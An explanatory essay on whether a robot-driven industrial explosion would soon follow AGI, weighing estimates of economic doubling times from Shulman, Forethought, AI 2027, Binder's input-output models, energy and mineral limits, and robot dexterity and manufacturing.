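# Would a robot-driven industrial explosion follow soon after AGI?

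## What is an industrial explosion, and who expects one after AGI?

An industrial explosion is rapidly compounding growth in physical production, which could begin once robots and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour. It is one of the things that might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Much of the discussion about what would follow AGI concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and so improves faster and faster. That could happen largely inside data centres, but an industrial explosion would happen in mines, power plants and factories, and would also need machines that can do manual work.

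The usual measure of growth speed is the doubling time, which is 0.69/g years at a continuous growth rate of g per year. A quantity growing at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, and one growing at 69% a year doubles every year. The world economy today doubles every 15 to 20 years. People who expect an industrial explosion have in mind a doubling time of a year or less.

### Why output would compound

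Suppose a country doubles its factories and machines but not its workers. Each machine then has half as many people to run it, so output doesn't double. In the textbook growth model, where capital earns about a third of income, it rises by only about 26%. A second doubling adds another 26% but costs twice as much. Because the human population grows by only about 1% a year, building more factories soon stops being worth the cost.

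Machines that can do the work remove this shortage. Robots can then staff each new factory, and doubling both factories and robots doubles output, provided that energy and raw materials keep up. The owners can reinvest that output in more factories and robots. If the machine economy adds 10% to its stock each year, after replacing worn-out machines, it doubles in about seven years; if it adds 69%, continuously compounded, it doubles in one year. Copying alone gives steady exponential growth, even if the machines never improve. Better designs would raise the growth rate, since robots that take half the effort to make can multiply twice as fast.

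In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, defends the copying step by comparing people with computers. Japan has many times the population of Singapore and a much larger economy, and in general doubling the workforce can double output once capital has caught up. Doubling the world's computing power, however, has historically brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. Shulman argues that this is because computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks, so everything else ran short. That explanation seems right, but it also implies a problem for the argument. If a handful of essential tasks still need people, expanding the robot economy again means adding factories without workers. The argument in its pure form therefore assumes full automation, meaning that machines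 can do every task needed for production, including making and repairing machines.

### Shulman's case

Shulman gave his fullest account of the transition in June 2023, in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He starts from a point where AI already does AI research and skilled thinking costs almost nothing. Bodies, and especially hands, are then scarce. Robot makers produce very few hands, partly because nobody has the software to use them well, so humans would do the manual work at first. Shulman supposes that physical motions account for something like 10% of work in a rich country. If office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into construction and factory work, with an AI coaching each of them through every movement by smartphone and headset, the supply of manual labour would grow about tenfold before anyone built a new robot.

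Those workers would build robots in converted car plants. At the time of the interview, the robot industry made hundreds of thousands of industrial machines a year, and the nicer ones cost about $50,000. The car industry made over 60 million cars a year and took in more than $2 trillion. Shulman reckons that if the car plants produced the same mass of robots, they could make a billion human-sized ones a year. At a tonne and a half per car, 60 million cars would supply enough mass for 90 kilograms per robot. But $2 trillion spread over a billion robots is only $2,000 each, a twenty-fifth of the price he quotes. He grants that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots, and he expects most of the wage bill to disappear. Even so, a billion robots looks more like an eventual annual output than the first year's. His precedent, the conversion of American industry in the Second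 World War, took several years, though it was done without AI managers.

Shulman concludes that robots would be doing more physical work than all humans in less than a year, and that their doubling time would then be a matter of months. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matches the best workers and works around the clock might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so at a price of $50,000 it would pay for itself in months. Shulman does not treat this payback time as the doubling time, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, which the owner spreads over ten years or so. An industry that doubles within a year has to build an entire second factory for that year's production, which he thinks raises the capital cost about tenfold. He also expects larger scale, better designs and the removal of human cognitive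 labour to cut costs by a factor of ten or more. These savings would lower the price of the robot to $5,000, and the extra capital cost would raise it back to roughly $50,000, so it would still pay for itself in months.

Both factors of ten are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they don't cancel exactly. With no savings at all, a $500,000 robot doing $300,000 of work a year would still pay for itself in 20 months. The $300,000 is a weaker assumption, because it is what the work would fetch at today's wages. A billion new robots a year would push down those wages and the cost of anything robots make, including robots. Shulman notes that financial and physical returns diverge at this point. Payback in dollars is a rough stand-in for what finally matters, which is how much machine time, metal and energy go into the next set of machines.

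In the 80,000 Hours interview he extended the reasoning to chips and energy, which would have to double along with the robots. An H100, a leading AI chip of the time, cost about $30,000. If it ran software as capable as a professional who charges $100 an hour, it would earn that back in 300 hours. Expanding quickly would be expensive here too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion in plant and equipment, so duplicating its plants would take more than a year's revenue. But at professional rates, a chip would earn enough above its price to cover that expense.

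Energy is a tighter constraint. Shulman says the best solar panels return the energy used to make them in under a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts return it in about two-thirds of a year. These figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production, which a fast-doubling economy could not do. He still gets a doubling time of about a month for energy by assuming roughly another tenfold improvement, based on the past fall in solar prices from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. That improvement may happen, but it is an extrapolation, and present technology does not support a one-month doubling time.

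Shulman used living things to show how fast replication can be. Cyanobacteria, which run on sunlight, can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, while fruit flies, which have bodies and small brains, can increase a hundredfold in weeks. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, and an industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to scarce food, noting that farm chickens grow enormous in six weeks when they can eat without limit. He also pointed to the years that humans spend learning, which a copied AI skips. His examples establish that physics permits very fast replication, but they are poor evidence about how fast steelworks and chip plants could be replicated, because organisms grow without them.

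The available energy would limit the expansion on Earth. Humans use on the order of 10^13 watts, and about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would allow energy use to grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth would reach that limit in a decade, and Shulman expects industry to move into space at around that point.

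### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into stages. They present it as a rough research note and have limited confidence in it. The first stage is AI-directed human labour, much as Shulman describes. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, threefold from running every firm like the top firms, and twofold from people moving into manual jobs. This would be a one-time gain, after which human bodies would limit output. The estimate may also be too high, because top firms owe part of their lead to better equipment and products, which good instructions cannot supply immediately.

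Fully autonomous robot factories come next. A whole network of factories would replicate itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because people designed today's equipment for human bodies, and more specialised forms would follow. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, as bacteria show, and Davidson and Hadshar place their fastest growth in this stage, with doubling times of days or weeks.

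They expect all of this to start later than an intelligence explosion, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work and avoids the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. Documents and screen recordings also provide plenty of training data for automating it, whereas data on manual work is expensive to collect.

They also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly at first, for two reasons. The first is that robot technology may be improving more slowly than AI. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. This is weak evidence, because that range includes the figure for chips. The second and stronger reason is that physical production takes time. A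 company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has been trained, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots even after perfecting the design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

### The robot economy of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for such an economy. It is a month-by-month scenario, one of many possible ones, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China then set up special economic zones in 2028, where they waive red tape, at first to speed an arms build-up. Shulman had predicted something similar without the arms race, arguing that a place such as the United Arab Emirates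 would host construction that other countries forbid if it could multiply its income a hundredfold.

Trillions of dollars flow into the zones. Displaced workers come for the high pay and build factories, following detailed instructions that an AI gives them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories convert to robot production, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month, or 12 million a year, roughly an eightieth of what Shulman's converted car industry would make. The zone economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

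The support for that doubling time is thin. The authors describe it as a set of reference points, the most concrete of which is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison leaves out the steel mills, chip plants and mines that supply the factory, which would also have to double. The scenario also assumes that superintelligent AI designs and manages everything, so it forecasts a quick move from software to factories after superintelligence, which is a stronger condition than AGI.

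The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more than once. In a November 2025 note, it explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume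 that nobody deliberately slows development. They also cover only AI, so an earlier AGI would mean that an industrial explosion could start sooner, but the forecasts don't estimate how long the factories would take to build.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It still shows how fast the group thinks industry could grow. Even with negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production, world output in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

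### Other expectations

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined self-replicating robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert, and thought the economy could then grow by 30% a year or more, possibly doubling several times a year. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described his report as widely read in policy circles.

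In a 2000 paper on long-term growth, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the past as a sequence of growth modes (hunting, farming, industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He suggested that after another such step, the economy would double in a matter of days. He called this only a weak indication because there were so few past transitions to learn from, and the extrapolation does not identify a mechanism.

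Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the rate of progress will be quite different if people build the first million humanoid robots the old way and those robots can then run the whole supply chain, from mining to factories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more guarded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, because even with powerful AI, it takes time to build hardware and run experiments.

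The sceptics include economists who expect tasks that are hard to automate to hold back the rest, people with industrial experience who point to construction and permitting, and others who expect slow adoption or political restraint. Some sceptics doubt only the timing. In a November 2026 discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, though he expected AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

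### What "soon" could mean

People disagree about three things. The first is when, after AGI, robots will become capable enough to replace manual workers generally, since a robot that folds laundry is a long way from one that can repair a chip plant. The second is how long physical output will then take to double for the first time, which depends on how quickly old factories are converted and new ones are built. The third is how short the doubling time will become later, after many rounds of better machines. Someone can consistently expect a slow start and very fast growth later. The rates at which duckweed and fruit flies multiply are relevant to the later growth, but hardly at all to the start.

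## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

If machines could do every task in production, the economy's doubling time would depend on how much of its output it needs to build a copy of itself and how long construction takes. Researchers have estimated the doubling time from robot prices, official statistics on what industries buy from each other, and the breeding rates of animals. Most estimates for today's production methods fall between one and two years. Estimates for later technology go down to days, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

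### What a robot costs and earns

One of Forethought's calculations is close to Shulman's. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) and matches the best workers (twice the average output) would do $240,000 of work a year. Humanoid robots now cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and at $100,000 the robot would pay for itself in five months.

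Shulman's correction for the cost of new factories, which is tenfold for a one-year doubling time, applies here too. Its effect depends on the factory's share of a robot's price. A robot's work covers its full cost after about 1.1 years if that share is a fifth, about a year and a half if it is half, and two years if the factory is the entire price. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's corrected range of one to two years. They then suppose that half the cost of a robot today might pay for human thinking, which AI would supply almost free. This lowers their estimate back to about a year or less.

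Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a different calculation. US manufacturing holds $5.40 of physical capital for every $2.60 of value it adds in a year, so if all the added value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Complex factories take longer than that to pay off, because many need more than a year to build, but robots could run them day and night. Davidson and Hadshar also guess that superhumanly good management would make the capital two to four times as productive. They again arrive at a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

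Their note gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time. The main text puts it on the order of a year, while the appendix, after moving from idealised robots to real-world conditions, ends at "a few years". The longer estimate is easier to defend, because the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and even fast-selling goods such as solar panels and electric cars have doubled only about every two years.

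### How fast machines can make machines

A more careful estimate would trace the steel, power and machine tools needed to make each robot, and then the inputs needed to make those. Most of the necessary figures are in government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries, in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He and a colleague had suggested the capital calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, so the agreement between his results and theirs is not independent confirmation.

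The method starts from a material balance. Whatever an industry makes in a year either gets used up in making other products, replaces worn-out equipment, becomes additional equipment, or goes to consumers. If nobody consumes anything and the whole economy grows at a steady rate g, then for every good:

output = materials used up + replacements + g × capital stock

Suppose an economy produces a single good, and producing $100 of it a year requires $60 of capital. Of that output, $50 is used up as materials and $10 goes to replace worn-out capital. The remaining $40 can become new capital, so the economy grows at 40/60, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about a year.

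With 400 goods, the leftover steel, concrete and machinery must match what the new capital needs. This requires x = (A + D + gK)x, where x lists each industry's output, g is the growth rate, and A, D and K give the materials, replacements and capital needed per dollar of output. John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything, now called the von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's results, construction rises from 5% of output to about 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. No country has this mix, and in Binder's separate model of the transition, the shift takes several years.

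He calculated the rate for several working patterns, then added costs one at a time. Growth rates here are per year, and "day and night" allows for maintenance and other normal downtime.

| Costs included | Today's hours | Day and night | No downtime | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
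| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

At Binder's central prices, robots and computing have little effect on the doubling time. He assumes a $30,000 robot body and enough computing to match a human brain, based on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate. In his tables, raising these costs tenfold cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. That doesn't support the claim in his shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that a tenfold increase would have no significant effect. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true computing cost could be more than ten times the central estimate.

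### Waiting for factories

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a factory or machine and getting output from it. Lags matter little when an economy grows at 3% a year. But when it doubles every year, materials tied up for two years in a half-built plant could have become four times as much capital elsewhere.

The one-good economy shows the effect. Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, which start work after L years. The capital starting work now came from an economy that was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL), so steady growth has to satisfy

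g = a·exp(−gL)

If *a* is 0.8 and there is no lag, the economy doubles in ten months. A half-year lag lowers g to about 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time to 14 months. A two-year lag lowers g to about 0.38 and lengthens the doubling time to 22 months.

In the table, Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. Buildings and equipment each make up about half of the capital, so the average lag is 0.29 years. With a starting rate of 0.70, the formula then gives 0.59, the same as Binder's full model. Lags this short reduce growth but still allow it to be fast, though Binder is assuming that today's slowest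 factory construction and permitting would disappear.

### Minerals and fuel

To allow for poorer deposits, Binder doubles the capital that mining, oil and gas need for each unit of output. This more than covers metals, where he estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Iron, the main material, hardly gets harder to mine. Copper is the bulk metal in shortest supply relative to demand. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining that much again. Ores have declined from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy five times the present size, miners would be working ores of 0.25%, and each tonne of copper would need twice as much mining capital as it does now. At around 0.1%, the copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred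 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses before then, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.

Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would need at least 2,500 billion. An economy that doubled every year would therefore exhaust its oil in about two years. Natural gas could support roughly three doublings and coal many more, but burning that much of them would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

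The rates in the table, which assume that most energy still comes from fossil fuels, might therefore hold for only a short time. Binder also modelled an all-electric economy. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would grow at 0.37 a year at 2023 costs, or 0.45 at the costs projected for 2030. With nuclear power, it would grow at 0.50 at 2030 costs. These figures leave out construction lags. Including the average lag of 0.29 years lowers the solar rates to about 0.34 and 0.40, so the economy would double in 2.1 or 1.7 years. Even these solar estimates are optimistic, because four hours of storage would not power factories through the night. If fossil fuels are unavailable, a doubling time of two years summarizes current methods better than the one year in Binder's headline.

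### Who would want the output?

Every rate so far, except the one in the last row of the table, assumes that people consume nothing. To allow for consumption, Binder uses the standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In his illustration, this roughly halves the growth rate, to 0.32 a year. His essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This is shorter than a rate of 0.32 implies because it starts from a growth rate of about 0.83, before accounting for construction lags and costlier mining.

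One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. A fast-growing machine economy would mostly make machinery, metals and power plants and use them to expand, but somebody must still want that expansion. Binder estimates that giving everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could justify at least three doublings. He attributes growth beyond that to rivalry. If two equal countries can both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the production after two years. In the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* (2026), he added that competition makes restraint unstable. That is plausible for armed rivals, but it is a political claim, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

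### Chips and other hidden shortages

Other readers doubted that chip production could double every year. In Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that chips require fabrication plants, which require refined silicon, machine tools and dies. Some of the equipment is extremely specialised, and making more of it might take years, however much money was available.

Binder, replying under his forum name djbinder, argued that chip plants are too small a share of all physical capital to hold back the rest, and that the economy could offset their long lead times by building more of them in advance. The lag formula supports this for steady growth. At 0.59 a year, a plant whose materials wait two years costs about three times as much in forgone growth as one that starts immediately, and an economy can afford to pay triple for a small part of its capital. The argument fails if an AI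 worker needs far more computing than Carlsmith's central estimate, because chips would then no longer be a small part. Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could be a strong drag, but expected it to be short-lived. He also admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

Such a shortage could stay hidden because the tables are in dollars. Binder considers them detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely, and that seems right for steel or electricity. But if one category covers many kinds of machine, a surplus of pumps can offset a shortage of lithography tools in the tables. It is some reassurance that finer categories have raised the estimate. The free-labour rate for the US at today's hours is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with about 400. Across countries, the coarser tables give rates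 from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. These comparisons make it unlikely that the result is due to a quirk of American statistics, but they can't rule out a shortage of something that only one or two firms know how to make.

### Better methods and cheaper power

A robot economy would not use the production methods of 2017. Its factories would not need offices, canteens or vehicles with cabs. Building machines to last 30 years would be wasteful, since the economy would outgrow them in two or three. Cheap labour would also make older methods that used more workers and less equipment attractive again. Binder calculates that, with free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. When he lets production methods adjust in these ways, without new technology, his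 central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing offices and other costs of having people on site, and much less certain about those from using less durable machines and substituting labour for equipment.

Those faster rates depend on fossil fuels too. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an economy without the offices, powered by today's solar panels. Its maximum growth rate drops from 1.15 a year to 0.48, before counting lags, because the electricity industry would need almost 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Steelmaking and machine tools would each need less than a month.

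Today's solar farms take a long time to generate the energy used to make them, partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. No law of physics requires this to take a year, as a commenter on Forethought's note argued from the example of duckweed. Binder designed a system that lasts only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films, stapled to the ground, with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, and its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If the energy and time needed to build the factories that make the parts are included, it could double in 16 days, or in 32 days with factories as heavy as today's.

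Shulman assumed a one-month doubling time for energy by extrapolating past price falls, and this design makes that figure more credible. But the design exists only on paper. Nobody makes such perovskite panels at scale, and the battery catalyst, which has to last a year, has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Building about 100 terawatts of the panels, about five times today's world power use, would also exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

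Even if energy were free, with everything else the same, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so the whole economy would still take five or six months to double, rather than weeks. Steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could be made much faster, but that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy does.

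### Could it ever double in days?

Forethought bases its long-run doubling time of days or weeks on how fast animal populations can grow. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, and Davidson and Hadshar take them as evidence that machines complex enough to rebuild an industrial economy might eventually double as fast.

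These examples have the same weakness as Shulman's, since a population of rats can double without doubling the fields that feed it. Algae and duckweed are more self-sufficient because they live on light, air and dissolved minerals, but they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. No known organism both builds its own supply chain and makes complicated things. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that simple replicators could multiply first and then switch to making more complex machines. Nobody has built such replicators, and the growth of rat populations isn't evidence that anybody could.

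Their other argument uses learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. The figure is one to ten doublings for chemicals and 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, starting from a one-year doubling time, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed.

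They expect growth to stop when robots use about 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids. People have made fewer than 100,000, which leaves room for 30 doublings. The doubling time at the end would be a few hours on their middle assumption and a few days on their cautious one. On their most optimistic assumption it would be less than a second, which suggests the curves can't be extrapolated that far. Waste heat might also stop growth, and 80,000 Hours considers it the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around.

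The count of 30 doublings is misleading because it starts from an industry that barely exists. Shulman counted from today's energy use, which leaves only about ten doublings. If cost halves with every three doublings, ten doublings would make energy equipment about ten times cheaper and shorten a one-year doubling time to about five weeks, rather than to a few hours.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a kind of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back all the others. If robots and chip plants each accounted for half of the capital behind a one-year doubling time, making robots a hundred times cheaper without improving chip plants would still leave a doubling time of about six months. Lags have a similar effect, because a cheaper factory may take just as long to build. If every factory took a year to start producing, making capital ten times as productive would shorten the doubling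 time only from 15 months to five. To double as fast as rats, the economy would need chip plants that machines could build and start up in weeks.

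## How long would it take to build that economy from today's factories?

Today's economy has almost none of the robots that a fully automated one would need, and too few machine tools and power plants. Engineers would first have to make robots good enough to replace manual workers. Manufacturers would then have to produce them by the million, while heavy industry grew to a much larger share of the economy. In the most detailed model of this change, energy supply first doubles four to five years after machines can do every task. The time from AGI to that doubling would also depend on how soon robots can do the manual tasks.

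### Would AGI bring capable robots with it?

Binder thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a machine, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, call for spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. On this view, suitable machines already exist but have lacked competent control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.

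Some roboticists think hands are much harder than that. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept the information people need. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. In 2025 Tesla and the robot maker Figure were training their humanoids on video of people working, which doesn't capture touch. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

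He cites an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numb, she fumbled and took about four times as long, but she still lit it. Touch clearly helps a great deal, but a robot that needed half a minute could still be worth having if it was cheap and worked all night. Binder expects AGIs to make up for crude grippers with patience.

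Brooks's point about durability is harder to answer. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and Tesla has since run into the same problem. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk listed the hands, the AI and the durability of Tesla's Optimus robot as unfinished. The robot still has to last longer than a month of use. AGI could propose better fingers, but someone would still have to run them until they broke to find out how long they last.

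Training data may also be scarce. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot data set reported at the time held about one year of data. Simulation works well for teaching robots to fly and walk, but tiny errors in simulating friction and contact make it unreliable for teaching them to handle objects, and researchers can't yet recover exact finger movements from online videos. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, but he would put simpler robots to work first and use the data they collect for training. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from its package-sorting robots.

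The gap is smaller than it sounds because many robots can collect data at once. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. If 20,000 of them ran day and night, they would record 100,000 years of experience in five years, and a million robots would do it in about five weeks. Much of that experience would be repetitive, so it would be worth less than the same amount of text. But an AI that learned new jobs as quickly as people do would need far less data.

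In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself, including its mines, chip plants and power stations, if every human died, which is close to full automation. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Both forecasts count from today rather than from AGI, but Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so most of his delay comes from physical rather than cognitive obstacles.

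Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots. He cites the example of Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. Six years earlier it seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it hasn't done so, although the company has grown a lot. Lee suspects that thin profit margins held it back. If so, it is a poor guide to how fast a robot that could replace a factory worker would spread. His worry about repairs applies more widely, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be uneconomic at any scale.

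He also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because much of what the workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this work, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn by trial and error. The experts would still be there when an industrial explosion began, so AI's lack of their knowledge is more likely to delay the last steps of automation than the first.

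### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoids already do some paid work, but the jobs are narrow. Agility Robotics' Digit moves plastic boxes in warehouses. It has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers and moved over 100,000 boxes at one site with about 98% accuracy, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). In car factories, humans were still faster than humanoids in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

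Figure's results in September are better evidence of general ability. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Such data evidently helps robots a lot. But folding a towel requires little force and no sense of touch, so the test doesn't address Brooks's objection. Figure seems to have taken touch seriously anyway. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a Figure robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

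All of these results measure today's AI and robot hardware together, so they can't show how much more AGI would get out of the same machines.

### Making robots by the million

Even if AGI solved the control problem, companies would still have to manufacture the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long that would take. It puts 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, with output doubling every six months. It assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual tasks, and that money is not a constraint. It also assumes that ordinary human managers and workers run everything and that robots do not help to build robots.

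One of their methods is to look at past surges in production. American fighter-plane production was multiplying by 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 a year after it. For American tanks, the annual multiple rose from 2.6 to 4.5. Synthetic rubber production also grew very fast, but the United States took four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money. In the most comparable cases, the annual multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

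Their other method, checking the supply of parts and factories, gives lower numbers. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current supply would cap output at 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. That is still 30 times the 2025 output. Making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor nanometre precision, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. However, they assume simple hands. Tesla's design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and robots like that could need three or more times as many reducers.

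A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and 6 to 9 at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate is based on Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year from one small factory that currently makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière discount the target by 40%. That discounted figure is close to car plants' output per square foot, so it is reasonable for a mature factory but not for a new one.

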